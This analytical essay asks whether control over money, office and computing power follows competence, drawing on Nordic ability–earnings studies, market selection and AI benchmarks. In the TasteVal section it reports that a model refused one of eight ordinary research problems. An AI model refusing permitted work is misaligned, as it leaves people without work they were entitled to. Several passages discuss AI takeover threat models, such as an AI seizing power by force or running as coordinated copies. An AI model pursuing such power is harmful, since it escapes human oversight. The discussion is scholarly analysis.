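# How far control over resources follows competence among people and AI agents

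## Define competence and control separately

Competence is the ability to perform a stated kind of task well. Control over resources is the ability to decide how to use money, labour, computing power, land or force, whether or not one owns them. Economists have long studied how the two are related in wages and fortunes, and political scientists have done the same for public office. The relationship now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because many people forecast that AI systems will outperform people at most tasks and will therefore come to hold most of the power. That inference may be right, but it depends on how societies distribute money and authority, so nobody can settle it by measuring only how competent the systems are.

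### When intelligence means getting what you want

A popular definition of intelligence already includes success. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (16 May 2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that, by his own definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence simply means getting what you want, then "intelligence brings power" is true by definition, even in a world where the best mathematicians sweep floors.

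The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus. It is hard to distinguish from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of power, in *Power* (1938), as "the production of intended effects".

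Legg and Hutter's measure can handle the Stalin example, though, because it covers a wide range of environments, most of which the agent will never meet. Stalin did extraordinarily well in one of them, the Soviet Communist Party. To score him properly, one would also have to know how well he would have run a shop or designed a bridge, and his career is no evidence of either. Problems arise when people infer the score from a single career, which is usually all the evidence they have.

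In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tried a different fix, dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it needed. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quoted a similar idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. On this measure, a ruler no longer outscores a hermit merely for having an army. Simple division is crude, since ten times the money rarely buys ten times the result, but the underlying idea is sound. One can compare two performers by giving them the same task, tools and budget and seeing who does better. Competence in this sense is always specific to a task, and one can measure it without looking at any wealth or office it may have brought.

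Patel thinks that scientific and technical ability has little to do with extreme power. He observes that physicists don't run the world, and suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height. Games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside such games, power comes from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because his authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, yet Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink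 the world. He allows that a digital mind could have a politician's drives and skills, but doubts that AI systems will get them from their current training on economically valuable tasks such as coding.

Several readers thought this too comforting. One argued that power can require a lot of intelligence without selecting for the very highest, and doubted that someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma, appetite for power and tolerance of risk matter too, but ability is still one of the factors. The same reader agreed that collectives win but was not reassured, because a single AI is already a collective. It can copy itself, and the copies can share memories and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) more easily than people can explain things to one another. Another reply, printed with a crosspost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the example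 of the physicists. A great physicist may be hopeless in politics, and a politician may not know what physics would let him do with the labour he commands. Humans have to combine such talents across many people, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the group. One AI might have both talents and run as thousands of cooperating copies.

These replies are falsifiable, which is a merit. The one about copies is probably the strongest, because it accepts the premise about collectives and argues that copying removes the human bottleneck behind it. But it assumes that the copies pursue the same goals and that somebody lets them run. As the forum commenter grants, the number of copies depends on how much computing power one has, and the chips that supply that power have owners.

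### The trouble with national IQ

One piece of evidence in the essay is weaker than it looks. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones argues that a person's IQ only weakly predicts their income, while a nation's average IQ strongly predicts its prosperity. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation’s IQ matters more than your own* (2015) reports that one IQ point predicts 1% more income within a country and 6% more across countries. Jones attributes the gap to spillovers, arguing that high scorers save more and cooperate more readily, which also benefits their neighbours.

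The national IQ figures in this literature go back to a dataset that the psychologists Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. The demographer Rebecca Sear (2023) reports in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research* that Angola's figure comes from 19 people and Eritrea's from children in orphanages. Across sub-Saharan Africa, the samples Lynn included had lower scores than the ones he left out. According to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, Sear has counted 174 studies that use the data, and her complaints have led journals to retract two. Warne (2022) partly defends the figures, arguing that a national score describes how a population performs on tests now and implies nothing about inborn potential, so a low score may reflect schooling or unfamiliarity with the test. That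 is a fair account of what a national score could mean, but 19 people are still too few to represent Angola.

Jones finds the same pattern in international school tests, which do not depend on Lynn's selection of samples. The direction of cause is still uncertain, since children in poor countries more often come to school malnourished or ill. Jones builds on work with school tests by the economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who thought that simple cross-country estimates like theirs overstated the effect of scores on growth. According to a commentary on the book at the economics site Econlib, IQ correlates much more closely with job performance than with income. Egalitarian pay norms within each country may therefore hide part of the individual payoff, which would make the paradox smaller than it seems.

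Income per head is the wrong measure for a debate about power. Singapore and Finland, two of Jones's examples of high-scoring nations, are rich and well governed, but they are small and don't control much of the world.

### What counts as control

Control, like competence, needs a careful definition, because it can mean ownership, formal authority or practical control. Ownership is a legal claim. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a chip maker owns a small part of the company but decides nothing about its factories. Formal authority is the right, under some set of rules, to make a decision. A finance minister has it over a budget that she doesn't own. Practical control is the ability to determine what actually happens. An engineer with the only working password to a computing cluster has it, whatever his rank. The same person or organisation usually has all three, but an AI agent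 can easily have one without the others. An agent that has a company's login details may have practical control over its servers without owning anything or having any formal authority.

A hierarchy is an ordering in which some members decide more than others about the use of shared or contested resources. Unequal wealth alone does not create one; a rich stranger and a poor stranger form no hierarchy until both have a say over something. Those lower in a hierarchy do not always lose by it. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. The coach has what philosophers call power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Bales distinguishes this from power-to, the ability to do a broad range of things, which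 money and general-purpose technology both provide. One person can gain power-to without reducing anyone else's. For example, when a researcher grows rich by curing cancer, both the researcher and the patients can do more.

A resource share is the fraction of all relevant resources that one person, group or AI system controls. If actor *i* controls an amount *r*ᵢ, its share is *r*ᵢ divided by the total. Suppose two people control 100 units each. One of them invents a better way of mining, which raises her holdings to 300 units and, by making metal cheaper, raises his to 150. He has 50% more than before, but his share has fallen from a half to a third. The amount matters when he buys food, but the share is what matters in a bidding war or an armed conflict. Models that make influence proportional to share therefore fit bidding wars and armed conflicts best. These include models that bear on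 Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that humans can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence.

Adding up resources also requires a common unit. Russell gave the example of two artists who both want to paint good pictures and to be rich. If one succeeds at painting and the other at getting rich, there is no way to work out which of them has more power. Market prices provide a common unit for things that people trade, but they are little help with an army or a parliamentary majority.

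### Four links between ability and lasting control

For control over resources to follow competence, a competent actor has to perform well, other people have to notice, their recognition has to lead to the actor gaining control, and the actor then has to keep it.

An actor's ability shows in its performance only when it has the tools, the opportunity and the inclination to use that ability. Legg and Hutter mention a person with a great capacity to learn whose test results don't reflect it because they lack education. Illness, a bad manager or lack of interest can have the same effect.

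Performance brings recognition only if the people who give it can tell good work from bad and know whose work it was. The death rate among a surgeon's patients depends partly on which patients she accepts, not only on her skill. Outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what to a team's work, so a member who is good at taking credit may do better than the one who earned it. Econlib mentions imperfect information as one reason income and productivity could diverge.

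People can be recognized as competent without gaining control. Everybody agrees that Patel's physicists are brilliant, and they get prizes and professorships, but they don't command armies. Votes, seniority, inheritance and law all assign positions, and some of these ignore ability while others depend on a different ability from the one recognized. Because of pay norms, an employer may also know exactly who the best worker is and still pay her roughly what the others get.

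Those who gain control can lose it when rivals steal it, voters withdraw it, or weaker parties combine against them. An AI system that tried to seize power over people by force would face the same dangers. Bales points out that humans might retaliate by trying to shut it down, and that if there were several advanced systems, humans might ally with some of them against others.

The overall relation between ability and lasting control can be weak even when each of the four links between them is fairly strong. If each link has a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one, and ability affects lasting control by no other route, the correlation between ability and lasting control is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. With 0.7 at each link, it is about 0.24.

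In real societies, people also gain control over resources by other routes, such as inheritance, which requires no performance at all. Control also improves performance, since money buys tutors, instruments and computing power. Measured ability and wealth can therefore be correlated even where the wealth came first.

### Averages, the top, and what happens when ability rises

The claim that able actors end up with power may mean that they have more control on average, that the actors with the most control are the most able, or that raising an actor's ability raises its control. Evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another.

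Abler people can have more control on average even when the person with the most control is very unlikely to be the ablest. Suppose ability and control both follow a bell curve among a million people, with a correlation of 0.3. Spread is usually measured in standard deviations (SD), and a person 1 SD above the mean outscores about 84% of people. The person with the most control will be nearly 5 SD above the mean in control, but on average only about 1.5 SD above it in ability. Around 70,000 people are abler than someone at that level. Patel's remark about physicists is therefore evidence against the claim about the top, but hardly against the claim about averages.

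The claim that more ability brings more control is about what happens when one actor becomes more able, so comparing different actors does not establish it. Patel's readers disagreed about a hypothetical change of this kind. One asked whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points. Another bet that he would have been far less effective at obtaining power, reasoning that televised politics rewards instinct and punishes visible deliberation.

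For AI, this causal claim is the important one, because developers raise the ability of their systems every few months. But if all competitors improve at the same pace, their shares of control need not change. The control that a better model brings may also go entirely to the company that runs it. Another reader of the essay observed that the institutions making AI smarter also deploy it in the economy, defence and government, and concluded that intelligence and power may be more tightly connected for AI than for people. That could well be so, but it matters whether the power belongs to the AI or to those institutions.

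### A better experimenter on the same budget

An experiment from October 2026 shows competence rising while control stays the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the programs so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI research, and could last up to 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard for comparison.

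The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

This is competence at a stated task, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that the number depends on the problems, the budget, the coding agent and the experts. They chose problems that are easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The test also leaves out choosing which problems deserve work, which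 is a large part of a research director's job. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, a small example of a model not doing a task despite having the ability.

None of this gained the model any more computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the budget at 40 hours per attempt for everyone. Opus 5.5 therefore got the same hours as GPT-4, a 2023 model that scored 0.03 on the same scale, despite being about 85 times as efficient. Within that budget, Opus 5.5 had practical control, since it decided what to run and could cancel an experiment halfway through. It had no say over the size of the budget or whether there would be another. A laboratory that wanted the most research from each chip would have good reason to give its best experimenter more hours, whether that was a person or a model, but someone with authority over the chips would still have to agree.

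## Measure how closely income, wealth and office track ability

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every experimenter the same budget, so ability could not bring anyone more computing power. In society, ability may bring a person money or office, and researchers can check how often it does. The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where for decades the armed forces tested most young men at about eighteen and the state later recorded their earnings and occupations.

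Researchers need a measure of ability from before the outcome, because testing chief executives in their fifties can't show whether ability got them the job or thirty years of demanding work improved their scores. Earnings are the easiest outcome to find in registers, but most people spend theirs on living, so wealth is a better measure of what somebody owns, and public office is a better measure of formal authority. Researchers also have to choose between asking how much able people earn and how able high earners are, because the answers can sound quite different. The top of the range needs separate analysis, since a correlation for the whole population mostly reflects the many people in the middle.

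### Tests at eighteen

The Swedish examination took two days. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, describe four tests, of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Psychologists also interviewed each conscript and graded him on traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which economists call non-cognitive ability. The army reported both results on a nine-point scale, the stanine, where 5 is average and each step is half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points.

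These scores suit the purpose well because the men took the tests before university and careers, and most had no choice about taking them. In the years researchers use, at least 90% of each Swedish cohort enlisted. Finland tests men in their first weeks of service, so it misses those who never serve. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found scores for 80% of native-born Finnish men, but only 69% of those who were later in the bottom tenth of earners.

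Eighteen is still rather late to measure raw talent. As Terviö points out, the Finnish verbal and arithmetic tests partly measure what pupils learn at school. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) avoids much of this problem by using ability at age ten and earnings from age 20 to 65. But whether a man owed his score to his genes or his teachers hardly matters for the question of who ends up with resources. A bigger limitation is that the score leaves out everything he learned afterwards, such as how to run a factory or win over a committee. The interview captures some of his drive, but nobody asked him how much he wanted wealth or power.

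Women are almost entirely missing from the army's test data. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, used school grades instead and found that the returns to higher grades were about equal for men and women. This is some reassurance that the results for men also apply to women, but grades are a loose substitute for the test, since the two correlate only about 0.45 among men.

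The tests also don't separate the brilliant from the very able. In Norway, according to *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, the highest stanine covers everyone above the 96th percentile, so a man who outscores 97% of his cohort gets the same mark as the top scorer. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reviewed what is known about the quality of the tests and found surprisingly little, partly because the armed forces keep the tests confidential. The Norwegian test correlates fairly well with a standard adult intelligence test, at 0.72, as does the Danish one, at 0.82. For Finland, the review found only figures on how consistently men score when they retake the test. Random error in the scores weakens their correlation with success, so the true link between ability and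 success is probably somewhat stronger than the registers suggest.

### How able the top 1% should be

As a baseline for the data, suppose that ability and earnings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, roughly what a chain of four links would produce if each had a correlation of 0.8. Real earnings are more skewed than a bell curve, but one can rank people by earnings and convert the ranks to fit one.

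The top 1% of earners begins 2.33 SD above the mean. Their average is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by the share of people beyond it, or 0.0267 / 0.01, which is 2.67 SD. Their expected ability is the correlation times that figure:

0.4 × 2.67 ≈ 1.07 SD

If ability and income correlate at 0.4, the top 1% of earners would have an average IQ of about 116, which one person in seven exceeds. Their ability would vary around this average with an SD of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92. About one in eight of them would therefore be below the population average in ability, and about 9% would be among the ablest 1%. The correlation would have to be 0.75 for the top earners to average 2 SD above the population mean in ability.

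An average of 1 SD among the highest earners is therefore compatible with a strong link overall, and isn't evidence that luck or family connections matter more for them than for other people. Both may matter a good deal at every level, since a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in income unexplained.

The calculation is symmetrical, so the most able 1% would average 1.07 SD above the mean in earnings, around the 86th percentile. In the same society, very able people usually do well and most of the best-paid people are not especially brilliant.

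Researchers usually plot average ability against earnings percentile. The step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about ten times as large, in standard deviations, as the step from the 50th to the 51st, so the curve will turn upwards at the top even if the correlation is the same throughout. A curve that flattens there therefore needs an explanation.

### Sweden against Finland and Norway

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) followed 59,387 men in Sweden and found that cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme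 success "is more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

Terviö replied within weeks with a note on Finland. He followed the Swedish method as closely as he could, using the same nine-point scale and measuring earnings at the same ages. Below the top tenth of earners, the pattern was very similar in both countries. Average ability was flat across the lower part of the earnings range and began to rise at around the 40th percentile. Within the top tenth, unlike in Sweden, average ability in Finland kept rising, and more steeply, up to the highest earners.

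Terviö then extended the comparison to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg in *Steeper at the Top* (online 2024, print 2025). The abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *IQ matters more at the very top*, reports nearly the same pattern in both countries. Men in the top 1% of earners score 1 SD higher than median earners, who score about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%. Almost no men at the top have very low scores.

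| | Sweden: Keuschnigg and colleagues | Finland: Terviö | Finland and Norway: Bratsberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59,387 | 336,000 in the strictest sample | over 350,000 in each country |
| Earnings | wages over 11 years around age 40 | wages and business income, ages 35–45 | earnings rank |
| Ability | nine-point scale | nine-point scale and a finer score | cognitive test scores |
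| Average ability of the top 1% | about 1 SD above average, slightly below the next group | 80th percentile of test-takers | 1 SD above median earners |
| Slope near the top | flat, then slightly down | steeper | steepest of all |

The three studies' findings about the top 1% differ less than their titles suggest. All three put the average man in that group roughly 1 SD above baseline in ability, although the baselines differ slightly and the Swedish figure is probably a little lower. The findings do differ for men just below the top 1%. In Sweden, men at the 90th percentile of earnings are about as able as men at the 99th, while in the other two countries they are clearly less able.

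The Finnish numbers come close to the simple bell-curve example. With a correlation of 0.4, men at the 80th, 90th and top percentiles of earnings should on average be at roughly the 60th, 65th and 78th percentiles of ability. Terviö's figures are 60, 68 and 80. The example is less accurate about how much ability varies among men with similar earnings. It predicts that the middle half will span about 1.24 SD of ability at every level of earnings. In Finland, the middle half spans about 1.5 SD among men in the lower half of earnings and only 0.9 SD in the top 1%. Selection on ability is therefore tighter at the top than a single correlation would suggest, but many men of fairly ordinary ability still get there.

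The studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement, but the coarse scale isn't the reason, because Terviö got almost the same curve from the nine-point scale as from the finer score. The top 1% in Sweden is only about 590 men, so their average is accurate to within a few hundredths of an SD. Chance might therefore explain the small dip at the very top, but it can't explain the absence of a rise across the whole top tenth.

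In the Finnish earnings data, Statistics Finland replaces each wage in the top percentile with the median of that percentile, which affects almost 90% of the yearly wages of the men in Terviö's top group. Nobody can therefore use his data to compare the top 0.1% with the rest of the top 1%. If anything, the replacement should have flattened his curve, but it was still steep.

The Swedish sample is a more serious worry. According to the paper's description, quoted by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), Keuschnigg and colleagues began with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, and kept the fewer than one in eleven who had a compulsory test score and 11 years of earnings around age 40. Such a strict filter could distort the top of the curve if it removed able high earners more often than other men, for example because they started work too early or spent some years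 abroad. Terviö tried looser and stricter samples in Finland and the curve hardly changed, but he did not filter by year of entry.

Terviö suspects that the Swedish plateau comes from the line drawn between earnings and capital income. A successful owner can often take his income as dividends or let it build up inside the company, so a ranking by wages places him too low. If the ablest high earners do this most, they drop out of the top wage group and the curve flattens. But leaving business income out of the Finnish figures made little difference. Terviö also considers low effort on the test, because Sweden tested men before military service, including many who never served and may not have tried very hard. To produce the plateau, though, low effort would have to be especially common among future top earners. He could think of no economic reason why two such similar countries should differ,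 and called the difference a mystery.

Nobody seems to have explained the difference between the Swedish and Finnish results since. In *IQ & Income*, the pseudonymous blogger persistentruminator proposes that the Swedish men were earlier in their careers. In the Swedish paper's graphs by years since starting work, ability does appear to keep rising with earnings after 20 years, though more slowly above the 90th percentile. But career stage can't explain the main Swedish result, which uses earnings centred on age 40, as the Finnish result does.

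The Finnish and Norwegian result deserves more weight for now. It covers more than ten times as many men, holds in both countries, and has roughly the shape that an ordinary correlation produces. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have also published a replication package, so others can check the work. Even if the Swedish plateau is real, the data do not show that luck and family money explain it. The test does not measure ambition, social skill or what a man learned after eighteen, and any of these could separate the very highest earners from other high earners. The University of Amsterdam (2023), when announcing the study, left open whether other forms of ability are related to top wages.

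Terviö also examined how much the ablest men earned. Average earnings rose with test scores across the whole range, slightly more steeply at the top. Among the top-scoring 1% of men, 11% of yearly wages were in the top 1% of all wages in the country. These men were therefore far more likely than most people to receive very high pay, but most of their yearly wages fell below that level.

Whether one sorts people by earnings or by ability matters even more at the bottom of the earnings scale. In both Sweden and Finland, the very lowest earners score better than those slightly above them. Terviö guesses that people of all abilities have recorded earnings near zero when they fall ill or move abroad without telling the authorities. When he sorted men by ability instead, the pattern disappeared. A registered income close to zero is thus a poor guide to ability.

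### Ability pays more in the capital market

Wages give people only modest control over resources. A surgeon on a high salary controls much less than the owner of a chain of hospitals. Bastani and colleagues therefore compared earnings with capital income (interest, dividends and realized gains on property and shares). They studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, averaging each man's income over 2005 to 2007, when the men were between 30 and 56.

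A man who scored 1 SD higher on the test earned about 22% more and received roughly 80% more from capital. These figures come from regressions of the logarithm of each kind of income on the standardized test score, which gave coefficients of 0.2 for earnings and almost 0.6 for capital income. Higher scorers were also more likely to have any capital income, which the second coefficient leaves out because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

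Capital income is the amount saved times the rate of return. In logarithms the two add up, so the coefficient of 0.6 is the effect of ability on savings plus its effect on returns. Able men could have more capital income because they earn and save more, or because their parents left them more. Bastani and colleagues tested these explanations. The coefficient barely changed when they controlled for earlier savings, or for inheritances among the men whose inheritances they could observe. Education accounted for about half of the effect of ability on both earnings and capital income, so it could not explain the gap between the two. When they compared brothers, the gap shrank, but ability still mattered more than twice as much for capital income as for earnings. They also found that abler men earned higher returns on their assets.

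The coefficient for capital income rose from 0.45 in the 1990s to between 0.55 and 0.60 in the 2010s, while the coefficient for earnings stayed at 0.2. Taxes widened the gap between the two. The interview score mattered about as much as the cognitive score for earnings but much less for most outcomes in the capital market, perhaps because charm and persistence help more in dealing with employers than in investing.

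Bastani and colleagues describe ability as a much better predictor of capital income than of earnings, by almost a factor of three. That factor compares how much each income rises with ability, not how accurately ability predicts it. When ability is measured in standard deviations (SD), its correlation with an outcome equals the regression coefficient divided by the outcome's SD, and capital income varies enormously between people. Suppose the logarithm of earnings has an SD of 0.6 and that of capital income an SD of 2. The correlations would then be 0.33 and 0.30, which are nearly equal. Ability may therefore raise capital income more steeply than earnings and still leave a similar share of the variation in each to other causes.

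The steeper slope still matters for who controls resources, because even a small advantage in the yearly rate of return can compound into a large difference in wealth over a lifetime. A study of wages alone would not capture that difference.

### Chief executives and bankers

The head of a large company controls far more than he owns. Adams and colleagues matched the army's scores for 1.3 million Swedish men with company records from 2004 to 2010 and found 26,000 who had been chief executives. They defined a large company as one with at least 10 billion kronor in assets, about $1.2 billion at the time.

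Chief executives were abler than the population, and their ability rose with the size of the company. But the median head of a large company was only in the top 17% in cognitive ability, just under 1 SD above the mean, which is close to the average for the top 1% of earners in all three countries. The top 4% included 17% of these large-company heads. As a group, they were about level with doctors, lawyers and engineers, or somewhat above them, on the traits that Adams and colleagues measured.

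Those traits also included the interview score and height. The interview score was the best single predictor of becoming a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. When Adams and colleagues combined the three, weighting each by how much it helped a man get the job, the median head of a large company ranked in the top 5%. Companies evidently look for a mix of qualities, so judging executives by IQ alone underrates how selective boards are.

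Even so, for every head of a large company, more than a hundred other male managers had a better combination of traits than the median head but did not get such a job in those seven years. Since only half of the heads were above their own median, fewer than one in 200 of the managers with such traits reached the top. High scores alone therefore give a manager very little chance of running a large company. This doesn't prove that boards chose badly, because there are few such jobs and boards can see thirty years of experience that no test at eighteen could predict.

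Pay tracked position much more closely than it tracked the three traits. Heads of large companies earned 1,200% more than the population, and the traits explained about a tenth of that premium. Doctors, lawyers and engineers had much smaller premiums, and the traits explained them better. The unexplained nine tenths of the company heads' premium includes the value of skills that men learned on the job, so it is not necessarily luck. But Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits are not scarce among candidates, which makes it hard to command high pay for them.

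The most able people do not always build the most. Many founders had built up impressive businesses, but founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 SD lower on these traits than chief executives hired by companies without a controlling family, and heirs scored lower still.

These comparisons are all between different people at one time, but data on finance over time come closer to showing what happens when pay changes. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, report that average earnings in Swedish finance rose from 110% of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014. If banks had been bidding for talent, their staff should have become more able. Böhm and colleagues looked at army scores from 1990 onwards and at school grades, and found no improvement, either on average or among the best. Law, consulting and information technology employed more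 able people than finance and paid them less.

The extra money also didn't go mainly to the most talented people in finance. Pay rose in almost all of the industry's 30 most common occupations, including secretaries and doorkeepers, who hardly need rare financial skills. So few people emigrated that losing stars to London or New York can't have hidden an increase in talent. Böhm and colleagues think financial firms made rising profits in markets with too little competition and shared them with their employees. They can't rule out a role for some skill they didn't measure, but it would have to be unrelated to every measure they had. Their evidence is a good reason not to infer from a group's growing income that it has become more competent.

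### Politicians

One might expect elections to do worse than companies at finding able people, because economic models often predict that the less able will go into politics, since they give up less by leaving another career. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction on everyone who stood for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. Of these more than 200,000 candidates, about 50,000 won a seat. The researchers had the army's intelligence and leadership scores for men born between 1951 and 1980.

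Contrary to the prediction, politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented, even though they had been earning more and so had more to lose. Ability rose with the level of office, from unsuccessful council candidates to ordinary councillors, mayors and then members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were as strongly selected for ability as people in elite occupations.

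Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether politicians score well only because rich families have privileged access to office and also raise abler children. They found that politicians were abler than their own siblings, and that the politicians' parents had almost the same mix of incomes and occupations as the population as a whole. Family background therefore can't explain much of the pattern. Siblings also differ in other ways, including how much they care about politics, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of ability.

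Sweden is a favourable case because it has been a full democracy for a century, parties draw up the lists of candidates, and the public pays for most of the campaigning. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Sweden to the rest of the world, but their result refutes the idea that democracy must select against ability.

In Swedish politics, however, power does not quite follow ability. Members of parliament score highest on ability, yet Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Municipalities run schools, child care and elderly care, spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workers. A mayor helps direct a municipality's budget and staff, while most members of parliament have one vote out of 349.

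## Estimate how fast markets move wealth towards better judgement

A mayor's or chief executive's ability brings them control only if voters or a board recognize it. In a market, a trader who judges prices better than her rivals takes money from them even if nobody has noticed her skill, and she can then make bigger bets. Economists call this process market selection. In the very long run, it might put most wealth in the hands of the best judges, but people and companies don't last that long, so the speed matters.

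### Profit as a test of survival

The argument began as a defence of textbook economics against critics who said that managers don't know enough to maximize profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that they don't need to, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might well credit them with foresight.

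Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, that when a firm behaves as if it were maximizing its returns, "the business will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". People often credit him with the same argument about investors, but *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) traces that version to Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner in the 1960s. Cootner reasoned that traders who forecast consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values.

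Alchian himself was more careful, noting that profits go to firms that beat their actual competitors, so mediocre firms can prosper if the others are worse. He also allowed for luck, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. So we can't infer much about a firm's management from its surviving a hundred years unless we know how many firms started.

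### Wealth shares that follow Bayes' rule

Cootner's argument becomes exact for people who bet by the Kelly criterion. Someone with a favourable bet maximizes her expected profit by staking everything, but a single loss then ruins her. The Kelly criterion instead picks the stake that maximizes the average growth rate of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses what happens when everybody in a prediction market bets this way.

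In such a market, a share pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Call the price *m*. A bettor who puts the event's probability at *p*, higher than *m*, stakes this fraction of her wealth *w* on it:

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

Each dollar buys 1/*m* shares, so if the event happens she makes a profit of (1 − *m*)/*m* on every dollar staked. Her wealth becomes

*w* + *w* × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) × (1 − *m*)/*m* = *w* × *p*/*m*

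If the event doesn't happen, a similar calculation shows that the bettor ends up with *w* × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). Both formulas also hold for bettors who think the price is too high and bet against the event. The bets for and against balance when *m* equals the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Bayes' rule, which is used to revise probabilities in light of evidence, has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. The two calculations are identical if we treat each bettor as a hypothesis and her share of the money as its probability.

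Suppose Anna thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening in each round, Ben thinks 50%, and each starts with $50. The price is 0.60. Anna stakes a quarter of her money, $12.50, on the event, and Ben stakes a sixth of his, $8.33, against it. The event happens in the first round but not in the second.

| | Anna (70%) | Ben (50%) | Price for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50.00 | $50.00 | 0.600 |
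| After round 1 (event happens) | $58.33 | $41.67 | 0.617 |
| After round 2 (event doesn't happen) | $45.65 | $54.35 | 0.591 |

This sequence had a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under Anna's belief and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under Ben's. A statistician who initially considered the two beliefs equally likely would now give Anna's a probability of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.25), or 45.65%, which is exactly her share of the money.

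If Anna is right about the 70%, the logarithm of her wealth relative to Ben's rises on average by

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

in each round. This quantity is the relative entropy of Ben's belief, a measure of how far it lies from the truth. After 50 rounds Anna would typically own 98% of the money, though Ben would still have about an 8% chance of being ahead. But she has a huge advantage. If the true chance were 52% and Anna knew it, while Ben still believed 50%, she would need about 5,100 rounds to get equally far. For small errors, relative entropy grows with the square of the error, so an advantage ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as long to pay off.

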